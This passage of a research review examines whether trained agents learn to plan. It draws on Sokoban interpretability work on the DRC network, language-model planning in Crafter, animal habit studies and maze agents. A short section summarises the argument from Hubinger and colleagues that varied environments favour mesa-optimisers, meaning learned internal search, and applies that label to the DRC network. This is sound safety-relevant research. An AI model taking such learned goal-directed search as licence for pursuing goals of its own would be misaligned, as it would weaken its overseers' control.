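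Always reacting gave very poor results largely because the experiment was set up so that half of the layouts were new to the reactive policy. The results from changing the conditions are more informative. When Labiosa and Hanna raised the penalty for planning, the controller planned less, even though the reactive policy was still poor on unfamiliar layouts. When they made some moves go wrong at random, the share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, mostly replacing long plans. When every layout was familiar to the reactive policy, the controller stopped planning altogether.

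In the final experiment, the reactive policy kept learning. Each time the agent planned, the researchers saved the planner's moves and trained the reactive policy to copy them. The controller tended to plan where the reactive policy was uncertain, so the planner produced examples where they were most useful. As the reactive policy became more certain, the controller planned less. In all three environments tested (Box Push, DoorKey and Maze), the agent eventually used only the reactive policy.

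This is the clearest demonstration of amortisation so far, because the same agent plans at first and later manages without it. But the standard set-up had only 20 layouts per environment, few enough for a network to learn the answer to each. Labiosa and Hanna leave open what would happen if the reactive policy were too small to learn every answer, or forgot old ones as it learned new ones. They also gave the agent a perfect planner from the start, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would develop its own planner through model-free training and then stop using it.

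### Language models that plan too often

Language models can plan in writing, which makes it easy to count how often they plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied such planning mainly in Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off enemies. The model receives a description of its surroundings and replies with an action, or with a new plan followed by an action.

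They first tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model from Meta, without further training:

| Planning | Average score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

The agent that planned at every step wrote more than three times as much text as the one that planned every four steps, and scored lower. Lost time can't explain this, because the game pauses while the model writes. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent planning makes behaviour unstable, since each new plan may contradict the last. In a second task, where the model had to find its way through a partly hidden network of nodes, the agent that planned at every step also turned back most often, though the agent that never planned turned back a lot too. Planning can therefore make an agent perform worse even when it uses up no time in the task,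 if the plans are poor enough.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Some versions first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger model, with or without its written plans. Reinforcement learning came afterwards:

| Training | Never plans | Decides when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

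Without prior imitation, the model that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't, but with prior imitation it did much better. This is what we would expect from Hanna and Corrado's result, because reward can strengthen planning only if plans already improve what the model does next. However, after reinforcement learning, the model without prior imitation still made unhelpful plans and wrote about 10,800 tokens.

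After imitation training, reinforcement learning made plans rarer and shorter. Paglieri and colleagues also tried penalising the model for every token of a plan. It then planned even less, and its score hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the model had begun to internalise planning, doing in its weights some of what it had previously done in written plans.

"Internalise" could mean two things here. The model may have learned direct responses that make a plan unnecessary, which would be full amortisation, or it may still work out later moves in its internal activity instead of in text. Scores and token counts can't distinguish these possibilities, and the researchers did not examine the model's internal activity. A penalty on written tokens removes written plans but does not penalise internal planning.

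### Habit and planning in animals

Psychologists had already studied a similar change in animals. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. The experimenters then make the food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. They let the rat press the lever again but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new from the result. A rat that works out what the lever leads to should press less, whereas one that relies on a cached value should keep pressing, because that value doesn't record which food it came from.

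Rats with moderate training press much less, while rats with extensive training press about as often as before. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained this pattern, which resembles amortisation, by accuracy instead of speed. In their model, one system searches a tree of possible outcomes and another looks up cached values, and the less uncertain estimate of an action's value is used. Search makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact immediately affects every value that depends on it, but each step adds some error. Cached values take longer to become reliable but avoid this error, so the model uses them after enough training.

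The model also accounts for two exceptions. Rats that can choose between two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to a change in the food even after extensive training. In the model, their experience is spread over more possibilities, so the cached values remain uncertain. Entering the food tray also remains sensitive, although the evidence is weaker. This action is the last one before the food, so working out its value takes less search.

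Experiments on the brain suggest that training changes which system controls the lever but leaves the planning system intact. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region that supports habits, learn the task fairly normally but remain sensitive to the change in the food. Damage to another region, the infralimbic cortex, can restore planning in rats that had already formed the habit. In a trained network, however, the same weights may serve both habit and planning, so further training could overwrite a planner that the network no longer uses.

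Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, brought time into the explanation. In their model, an animal deliberates about an action only if

$$\text{VPI} > \bar{R}\, d.$$

VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much reward the animal can expect to gain from knowing the action's exact value. $\bar{R}$ is the average reward it earns per second, and $d$ is the number of seconds deliberation takes. An animal that earns 0.1 per second and needs two seconds to deliberate should do so only if it expects to gain more than 0.2. The expected gain is large when the cached estimates of two actions overlap so much that better information could change the choice. The gain shrinks as training separates the estimates.

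In their simulation of the lever task, the animal was still deliberating after 40 training trials. In a longer run of 240 trials, deliberation time fell to zero after about 100. Similarly, real rats in mazes pause at junctions and look from one side to the other, but do this less as they learn. People also respond more slowly while learning a rule than when applying it, and slow down again after the rule changes.

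The model predicts that planning will continue when two options are almost equally good, because their estimated values never become clearly different. Rats trained extensively with two equally attractive foods remained sensitive to a change in one of them. Daw and colleagues attribute the same result to the greater complexity of the task. Using two foods of clearly different value would distinguish the two models, since Keramati and colleagues expect a habit to form in that case. However, their model favors planning by assuming that it always gives the correct value.

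Habit and planning can also coexist in people. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (2023) describes an experiment in which Hardwick and colleagues taught people to press a different key for each of four images. One group practised over 4,000 trials and the other about 40. The researchers then swapped two of the keys. When people had to respond quickly, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. With more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups did equally well, so a slower process could still correct the habit.

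The habit's influence also varies. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) reports that at least half of the participants adjusted it depending on whether the habit matched their current goal, even under a 600-millisecond time limit.

### An agent that goes on planning

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained an agent that still plans after training, even though planning takes time. The agent moves through a 4 × 4 maze where walking off one edge leads to the opposite edge. Each episode lasts 20 seconds and has a new arrangement of walls and a hidden goal. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it gets a reward and starts again from a random square, so faster trips earn more reward.

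At every step, the agent either moves, which takes 400 milliseconds, or runs a rollout, which takes 120. In a rollout, it imagines up to eight moves chosen by its own policy and predicts where they lead, using a model of the maze that it learned alongside the policy. It then receives the imagined moves and a prediction of whether they reached the goal as input. A rollout takes 0.3 times as long as a move, so it saves time if it shortens the trip by more than 0.3 moves on average.

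After 8 million training episodes, about 30% of the agent's steps were still rollouts. It ran more of them when it was far from the goal and at the start of a trip. When Jensen and colleagues prevented rollouts, the agent collected less reward. It also did worse when they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing, so the agent had learned when a rollout was worth the time.

To test the rollouts' effect, the researchers made the agent run a set number before a trip and then allowed no more. Trips became shorter with each additional rollout, up to at least 15. When the researchers withheld the rollouts' results from the network, trips shortened much less, so most of the original improvement came from the imagined moves rather than the extra computation. A rollout that reached the goal made the agent more likely to take the first imagined move, and one that failed made it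 less likely. The agent was therefore planning in the ordinary sense, since it judged possible futures before it moved and acted on the result.

The researchers supplied the rollout procedure, so the agent had to learn only when to use it and what to do with the results. The agent's behaviour matched that of 94 people given the same task to a limited extent. They also thought for longer when they were far from the goal. The correlation between their thinking times and the agent's tendency to run a rollout was 0.19, and it fell to 0.07 after allowing for distance.

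An optimal policy for these mazes would still act at once if it could work out the right move for any maze in a single step. But there are about 270 million possible mazes, the agent could have seen at most 3% of them in training, and its network has only 100 recurrent units. In the joint training by Labiosa and Hanna, by contrast, the reactive policy could practise on the same small set of layouts until it no longer needed the planner. The difference suggests that varied layouts keep training from amortising planning, although the two agents also differ in their networks, their planners and the penalty for thinking.

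## The view that agents do learn to plan in the right task with the right network

The strongest evidence that model-free training can produce planning comes from DRC, the network that Guez and colleagues trained on Sokoban. Labiosa and Hanna gave their agent a planner from the start, and Jensen and colleagues gave theirs a procedure for imagining moves, but DRC had neither, and its training rewarded only good moves. Researchers can now read its moves from its internal activity dozens of steps in advance, change them by editing that activity, and trace in its weights how it puts a route together.

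### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

Most of these researchers use a version of Sokoban with an 8 × 8 playable area that contains some walls, four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved.

The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, gets 10 for finishing the level, and receives a small penalty for every step. An early push onto a target therefore brings a reward even if it makes the level impossible to finish. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level where their network starts by moving one box a square to the right, then pushes a second box towards its target, which cuts a third box off from its own target. The level is easy to finish if the player starts with the second box.

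Guez and colleagues used trained networks to sort their levels by difficulty. The easy levels came straight from a level generator. To find medium levels, they took a small DRC network, erased its memory at every step, and kept the levels it failed ten times in a row. They collected the hard levels similarly, using a full-sized DRC that had trained on easy and medium levels.

The network with no memory solved about 95% of the easy levels, so most of them don't require an agent to carry a plan from one move to the next. The medium and hard levels are a better test of whether an agent does this.

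### A network that repeats its steps

DRC's internal activity is laid out as a grid that matches the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The standard version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs them three times before each move. If $i_t$ is the processed picture of the board and $s_{t-1}$ is the activity left over from the previous move, the new activity is

$$s_t = f_\theta(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

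Here $f_\theta$ is one pass through the three layers, which researchers call a tick. Each layer combines information from neighbouring squares only, so most information travels one square per layer, or nine squares over the three ticks before each move. A summary of the whole board travels faster. After the third tick, a small conventional network turns the activity into a move and a value estimate. The activity then carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished computation.

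Guez and colleagues compared DRC with other networks on easy levels that were not in the training set. Three of the others had planning built into their design:

| Network | Design | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Grid-shaped memory, repeated layers | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Many layers, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | Fewer layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
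| I2A | Learns a model and imagines moves with it | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM | Memory without a grid layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged as a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Layers that imitate value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The networks with built-in planning did worse than an ordinary convolutional network. DRC learned much faster than ResNet and failed a quarter as often, although its final lead looks small.

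In a simpler task, the agent had to cross a 32 × 32 grid full of fixed obstacles, without any boxes. VIN, which suits this task well, solved 80% of the grids after a million steps, compared with 30% for DRC and 3% for a plain convolutional network. After ten million steps, DRC solved 99%, VIN 97% and the plain network 90%. The networks thus differ much less on this task than on Sokoban.

DRC(3,3) also generalised well. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move. After training only on levels with four boxes, DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1).

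Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to help an agent progress to harder ones. This fits the evidence from path-finding tasks that models learn long computations more readily when a shorter version of the computation helps with some problems.

Finally, the researchers made trained networks wait at the start of medium levels. These thinking steps raised DRC's success rate by about 5% but did not help the LSTM. The LSTM could also store intermediate results, so memory alone isn't enough for a network to benefit from extra time. The network must also have learned a computation that gives better results when it runs longer.

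### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3). Besides the probes for box moves, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the player will next enter each square. Both kinds did far better than comparison probes that saw only the board. Adding the activity at the eight neighbouring squares to the probes' input helped little, so the network stores its predictions about a square at the matching position in its grid.

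When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Some were wrong or missing, particularly on the player's path, but the network usually corrected them within a few moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels, leaving out the first five steps because the plan was still forming. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed moves and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect probe. The probe for box moves scored 86.4% and the probe for the player's moves scored 72.3%. The box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

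Inertia may have made Janny and colleagues' robot easier to predict, but it is a much less likely explanation here, because the boxes' routes turn corners and the player walks back and forth between pushes.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these predictions, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a longer one. Without any intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then edited the network's activity to indicate that the squares on the short route would never be used, and added an arrow at the start of the long route. They removed the arrow as soon as the agent followed it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

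| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random edit of similar size | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random edit of similar size | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers supplied only the first arrow, but the network filled in the rest of the long route and the agent followed it. A reactive policy might have taken the first step and then returned to its usual responses. However, the levels were simple and hand-made, with 25 of each type that the researchers rotated and reflected to make 200.

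Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on about 24,000 situations from hard levels, editing the network's activity to send a box in a different direction. The box went the chosen way in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have pushed the box somewhere it could not get out of, such as against a wall it would later have to leave. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

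Edits to the player's direction worked much less often, in 7.1% of cases on average and 20.7% when any direction counted. This suggests that the network mainly computes where the boxes should go, and the player's path follows from that. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

### Pacing to gain time

The plan takes time to form. When Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps (15 extra ticks), the plan they read from its activity became steadily more accurate. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. The levels that the network solved only after more thinking tended to have longer solutions.

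Extra thinking time helps largely by making the network less greedy. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not without them. Without the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. With the extra time, it took longer to place the early boxes but finished the level.

The network has also learned to gain time. The player sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and the delay makes later rewards count for less. At the training discount of 0.97 per step, the finishing bonus of 10 is worth 4.0 when it is 30 steps away. A five-step loop reduces that to 3.4 and adds 0.5 in penalties. The loop is still worthwhile if it prevents a push that would forfeit the bonus.

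Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such loops on medium levels, mostly starting in the first five steps. They give several reasons to think that most loops serve to gain time:

- On hard levels, the plan was worse when a loop began than at comparable moments without one, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%.
- The plan then improved 60% faster per step than it did outside loops.
- Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early loops.
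- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

They also trained networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the agent waited instead of walking in loops, while the total time it spent on both stayed about the same. Some loops remained, so a few may be mistakes.

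The agent still paced after two billion training steps, although it could save time by storing the right response to every level. The DRC network may be too small to store them all, or the time the agent still loses by pacing may be too short for training to remove the habit.

Most of the benefit of thinking steps appears within the first 70 million training steps, and it grows a little until about 200 million. After that, it holds on hard levels but slowly fades on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network learns better rules for when to think on medium levels and so becomes less shortsighted by default. If so, thinking steps help less on those levels because the network already takes the time it needs.

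The network may instead have learned more direct responses to medium levels and so need less planning there. The fading effect alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Counting loops at different stages of training would help, because they should become more frequent or better timed under the first explanation and rarer under the second.

### How the network builds a route

Probes show what information a network contains but not how the network computes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the computation from the weights of the DRC network that the earlier study had trained. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction.

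Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. The plan is therefore stored mostly in the path channels. Some of them hold moves for about the next ten steps and others hold later moves, so the network can represent two boxes crossing the same square in different directions at different times.

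The network builds a route in four stages:

1. It marks squares next to each box and each target with possible directions of travel.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights favour going straight, so marks turn a corner mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. It puts negative numbers at walls and other obstacles, which stop the marks from spreading further.
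4. Where marks for different directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the others.

The weights that extend the marks encode where a box ends up after a push, and the negative numbers rule out impossible moves. Together they form part of a model of the game, although the training algorithm did not include one.

The same weights let the network abandon a dead end. In one 20 × 20 level, marks spreading back from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned at a wall and hit another wall. The negative number at that wall spread back along the route and weakened it, until the other branch from the junction replaced it. That branch met the marks coming from the box and completed a correct route.

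When the researchers made the negative numbers positive, the network's planned route went straight through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was collapsing next to a negative number. Reversing the number's sign stopped the collapse in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for the next few moves, where negative numbers also have other uses.

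A prediction about larger boards also proved correct. The earlier study had replaced the network's final layers, which accept only 10 × 10 boards, with probes. The network could then move boxes through zigzag corridors, but only on boards up to 15 × 15. The later analysis showed that marks fade as they spread, so the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain them by 1.2. The network then solved zigzags up to 25 × 25 without further training.

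The researchers found path channels and the weights that extend them in four other networks trained from different random initial weights, and they found competition between directions in most of the four. In the main network, this competition was in place after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. The network therefore learned to plan before it had exhausted simpler rules, even though it still made greedy first pushes long afterwards.

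### Whether this is search

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024 that their network probably does not search, partly because they found no estimate of each plan's value. They also saw the network revise its plans but did not find several plans at once or any mechanism for choosing between them. The thinking time a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

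*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* provides some of the missing evidence. In a level with two equally good routes, the network's activity showed both at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore represent alternatives at the same time and select one.

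It is less clear that the network compares how good the routes are. The researchers gave it a head start on two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, leaving each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer route, but when they left that route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The network normally chooses short routes because their marks meet first, not because it has estimated their length or cost.

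The researchers nevertheless compare the strength of the marks to a value function, because the strength falls when a route is blocked and determines which route the network selects. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Whether the network searches depends on whether the strength of the marks counts as an estimate of a plan's value. The network discards routes that cannot work, but the test with two unfinished routes suggests it doesn't rank workable routes by expected reward.

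The network does plan under Bush and colleagues' definition, which does not require search. In one of their examples, the network first plans to push a box down a short corridor, which would block the corridor and leave the player no way to get behind the box. Within a few ticks, it replaces this plan with a longer route that works.

The main gap in the explanation is how boxes affect one another. The known mechanism explains well how the network finds a path for one box to one target, but Sokoban is hard largely because moving one box can block another. The researchers can't yet explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, and moving an obstacle or the player by one square sometimes changes its choice for no apparent reason. In one level, the agent tries indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target.

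### What the network's design contributes

Networks with no memory and no repeated steps also solve most easy levels. In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, ResNet solved 97.9% of easy levels after two billion steps of training, against 99.3% for DRC. On medium levels, it solved 59.4% against DRC's 76.6%. The success of these networks on easy levels could mean that they have learned shortcuts that work there, or that they plan in a single pass through their layers, and there is evidence for both.

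Yet a probe could also predict future box moves from ResNet's activity, with an F1 score of 84.5% on medium levels. The plan formed over the early and middle layers. ResNet has no memory, so it can't benefit from thinking steps or pacing. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet. Repeated steps are therefore not necessary for planning, and a network that doesn't benefit from extra time may still plan.

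Guez and colleagues tested the value of repetition more directly with DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and runs each once per move. It runs as many layers in total as DRC(3,3) but repeats none. When both networks trained on medium levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of levels, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3). On easy levels, one layer repeated nine times was less effective than either network. Performance seems to depend on having enough steps of computation in sequence and enough different layers to carry them out.

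A memory that keeps the layout of the board helps a great deal. The LSTM could carry information between moves, but it compressed the board into a list of numbers and solved only 74% of easy levels. In DRC, each position in the memory matches a square, and each layer passes information to neighbouring squares, just as boxes move from one square to the next. This makes it easy for the network to learn to extend a route by one square, and it uses the same weights to do so everywhere on the board.

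DRC has no built-in search procedure, but its design suits a puzzle in which everything happens between neighbouring squares. VIN shares the grid layout and does have a built-in planning procedure, yet it solved only 56% of Sokoban levels. Its procedure is probably better suited to one agent crossing a fixed map than to four boxes that can block one another.

Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment. Planning is easier in Sokoban because the player sees the whole board, the rules are fixed, and nothing changes between moves.

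### An agent that forages

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning under very different conditions. In their environment, ForageWorld, an agent tries to survive on a 96 × 96 grid and sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It eats cows, drinks from lakes, sleeps and avoids predators. Cows run out where the agent has been eating, so it has to leave and come back later. The reward is highest, at 0.5 per step, when health, food, water and energy are all above half. Each episode has a new map.

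The agent learned with PPO and had a general-purpose recurrent memory of 512 units with no grid layout. In most experiments it was also trained to predict its position relative to its starting point.

Agents mostly stayed near the start until about 20,000 rounds of training, when they suddenly began to travel further. Trained agents explored a new map in widening loops and later returned to food patches by direct routes. According to a statistical model of their choices 50 steps before they ate, they preferred patches where they had eaten less, met fewer predators and seen more cows. An agent without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

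This behaviour shows that the agents remember places and weigh several facts about them. They could still be following a learned response, such as heading for the remembered patch with the best mix of features, without predicting what would happen on the way.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict the agent's position from its memory. The decoder predicted where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later, relative to the starting point, better than a baseline based on how far agents move on average. The researchers take this as evidence of long-range planning.

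The evidence is much weaker than for DRC. The baseline allows for how slowly agents move but not for their habits, such as occasionally returning to the starting point. A decoder that can read the agent's current position could use those habits to predict its later position, even if the agent had planned nothing. The decoder also could not predict positions relative to the agent, though one might expect it to if the memory contained a planned route from the agent's current position.

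The position signal, which the researchers read as a plan, also came from the second training objective. When they removed that objective and trained the agent on reward alone, the decoder did no better than the baseline, and the agent did worse in large arenas. Learning to track its position evidently helps the agent.

The study's causal evidence comes from removing whole components, such as the memory or the position objective. These removals show that the agent needs the components, but they don't show that it follows the future positions the decoder predicts. A test like those on DRC would change the predicted destination in the agent's memory and check whether the agent went to the new destination.

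## Whether harder environments make agents plan

If agents rely on simple rules because their tasks are easy, harder tasks might make them plan, but that depends on what makes the task hard and on whether training can produce a planner at all. Some networks trained on Sokoban, where one bad push can ruin a level, do learn to plan. In other hard tasks, agents have instead learned to explore, to remember or to repeat a routine.

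### The argument that varied tasks favour search

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) make a theoretical case for this prediction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They argue that varied environments make training more likely to produce a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that runs its own search. Such a system can work out the best action for its current situation, whereas a fixed rule has to suit every situation. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

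They illustrate this with a small model. It measures optimisation in bits, and each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ environments. It can use $f(x)$ of them to build a network that does $x$ bits of searching for itself in whichever environment it meets. It spreads the rest over the $N$ environments as tuned responses. The best amount of internal search is then

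$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

One more bit of internal search improves the agent's choices by a full bit in every environment. One more bit of tuning adds only $1/N$ of a bit to each. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that $P$ is 1,000 and that $f(x) = x^2$:

| Environments | Best amount of internal search | Total bits per environment | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
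| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 32.5 | 20 |

With two environments, internal search adds almost nothing. With 50, it adds more than half again to what tuning alone achieves.

The model assumes that each environment needs a completely different policy. Hubinger and colleagues admit that many of their simplifying assumptions are questionable, and this one is false for most mazes. Ten thousand mazes may need only a handful of rules, such as heading for the goal and turning along walls, so $N$ can be far smaller than the number of layouts. New layouts make planning more useful only if the agent's existing rules fail on them.

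Hubinger and colleagues also appeal to simplicity, since a search procedure can be shorter than the many responses it replaces. They suggest that if training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general path-finder even from a single long maze. But when Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in a single house, the agents memorised its shortest paths.

Whether an agent learns to search also depends on its network and training algorithm. The network needs enough capacity, and memory helps because it lets the network store intermediate results and continue a computation later. An agent is less likely to learn to search if it is penalized for computing time or if programmers have already built in a search procedure. Training must also be able to reach the search procedure through a series of changes, nearly all of which improve performance.

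A harder task may increase the reward for planning, but it doesn't give the network more capacity or memory. It may also remove the easy successes that would let the agent learn to plan gradually.

### What makes a task hard

Each kind of difficulty leaves room for a different cheap strategy:

| Added difficulty | Cheapest strategy that can cope | When planning would do better |
|---|---|---|
| A larger map | A local rule with a longer range, or cached values if the map is familiar | When the map is new and wrong turns are long |
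| Hidden information | Exploration, then memory of what the agent found | Once the agent knows enough of the map to compare routes |
| Irreversible moves | A rule against moves that look fatal | When only later moves reveal the damage |
| Layouts that change | Cached values for a few familiar layouts, or wandering that avoids recent squares | When most of the agent's map is still correct |
| A pursuer | A fixed escape route | When the safest route depends on the pursuer's position |
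| Time pressure | Cached values | When a plan saves more time than it takes to make |

A task can therefore become much harder without making training more likely to produce a planner. Larger maps and irreversible moves most clearly show the difference between making a task harder and encouraging planning.

### A larger maze and a one-way door

Suppose an agent follows a rule that picks the correct branch at 90% of junctions. After a wrong turn, it goes back and takes the other branch, which adds six moves on average. In a maze with 10 junctions and a direct route of 50 moves, it wastes about 6 moves. In a maze with 20 junctions and a direct route of 100 moves, it wastes about 12. A perfect planner would need about 11% fewer moves than the agent in either maze.

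Suppose that one junction in the smaller maze has two one-way doors, and only one of them leads to the goal. If the rule picks the correct door 90% of the time here too, the agent fails in one maze out of ten, however long it keeps trying. A planner that sees the whole maze would never fail. With ten such junctions, an agent following the rule would reach the goal in $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of mazes.

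Doubling the size of the maze left the relative benefit of planning unchanged, but adding a single irreversible choice meant that an agent without planning sometimes failed completely instead of arriving slightly late. Training therefore favors planning much more strongly when a choice is irreversible, although the agent may not discover its mistake until the end of the episode.

An agent can also navigate a large maze by looking only one move ahead. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, trained a network on random walks through two mazes, Large and Giant. The network learned to estimate how likely a walk from one place is to arrive at another after a given number of steps. To reach a goal, the agent predicts where each possible move would take it and picks the one that most improves its chance of arriving. It then repeats the calculation from its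 new position.

The number of steps matters because short walks never reach a distant goal, while after a very long walk the starting point hardly affects where the agent ends up. In open space, the distance a random walk typically covers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a goal twice as far away requires four times as many steps. The network learned estimates for walks ranging from one step to thousands, and the agent tended to use the estimates for shorter walks as it approached its goal.

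Kong and colleagues demonstrate long routes through both mazes and call the method planning. But the agent simulates only one move ahead, whatever the size of the maze, and relies on estimates it learned in the same maze for everything beyond that move. A larger maze only requires those estimates to have a longer range.

This method can still work in a familiar maze with a one-way door. Random walks through the wrong door would never have reached the goal, so the estimates behind that door would be low. The door is a greater problem in a new maze, where the agent has no such estimates.

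Even in a new layout, a simple rule can prevent some irreversible mistakes. For example, a Sokoban player can avoid pushing a box into a corner with no target without looking any further ahead. Planning becomes useful when a push that looks harmless blocks another box's path ten moves later. The agent must then plan far enough ahead to foresee the blockage, which is why short plans did so badly in Labiosa and Hanna's box-pushing task.

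### Hidden information

An agent that sees only its immediate surroundings can't plan a route through places it knows nothing about. It first has to explore and remember what it finds, and these skills may be enough to reach the goal without planning.

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) trained recurrent agents in random 10 × 10 mazes. The agents saw only the 3 × 3 block of squares around them and rarely earned reward. Whenever an agent reached the goal, they returned it to the start of the same maze with its memory intact. Across 10,000 new mazes, agents reached the goal 96% of the time. On their last attempt, they scored 0.92 on a measure of how close their path was to the best one.

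The paths usually became shorter from one attempt to the next. Networks without the same kind of memory rarely improved this way. When Jin and Jia disrupted the parts of the network's activity most closely related to its paths, the paths doubled in length and the success rate halved.

The agents use what they remember about a maze. But an agent can shorten its path without comparing complete routes, by remembering which turns led nowhere and avoiding them next time. Jin and Jia themselves warn that short paths don't prove that an agent understands direction, distance or the arrangement of obstacles.

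Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that cutting an agent's memory from 512 units to 64 significantly reduced its performance in ForageWorld, where the agent also sees only its surroundings. This fits the prediction that complex tasks need networks with more capacity. However, an agent that didn't plan would also need a larger memory if it stored the locations of food, water and danger and followed a learned rule.

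An agent may not need to plan even in mazes it has never seen, if it only has to reach the goal and can take any route. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (Patsantzis, 2025) used a planner with a model of the environment to train a controller that has no model and sees only part of the environment. The controller solved every navigation problem that the planner solved, both in random mazes and on maps of lakes with wide open areas. The comparison covered which problems the two agents solved, not how short their routes were. The method learns logical rules and is not reinforcement learning, but the result still shows that varied layouts alone don't always make planning necessary.

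### Layouts that change

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied how often a shortcut was open. Their agent starts in the lower part of a square arena and must reach an invisible target at the end of a corridor along the top. It can always take a long route into the corridor. In some episodes, it can also take the shortcut, a gap partway along the corridor that is otherwise closed by a pink wall.

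Each agent had a small recurrent network and sensed the distance and colour of the walls along 12 lines of sight. It earned a reward of 1 at the target and nothing elsewhere. Each agent trained with a fixed probability that the gap would be open. Training continued for six million steps after the agent began to succeed.

All the agents quickly learned the long route. Those trained with the gap open in 10% of episodes ended up using it only about half the time it was open. Those trained with it open in at least 30% of episodes used it nearly every time.

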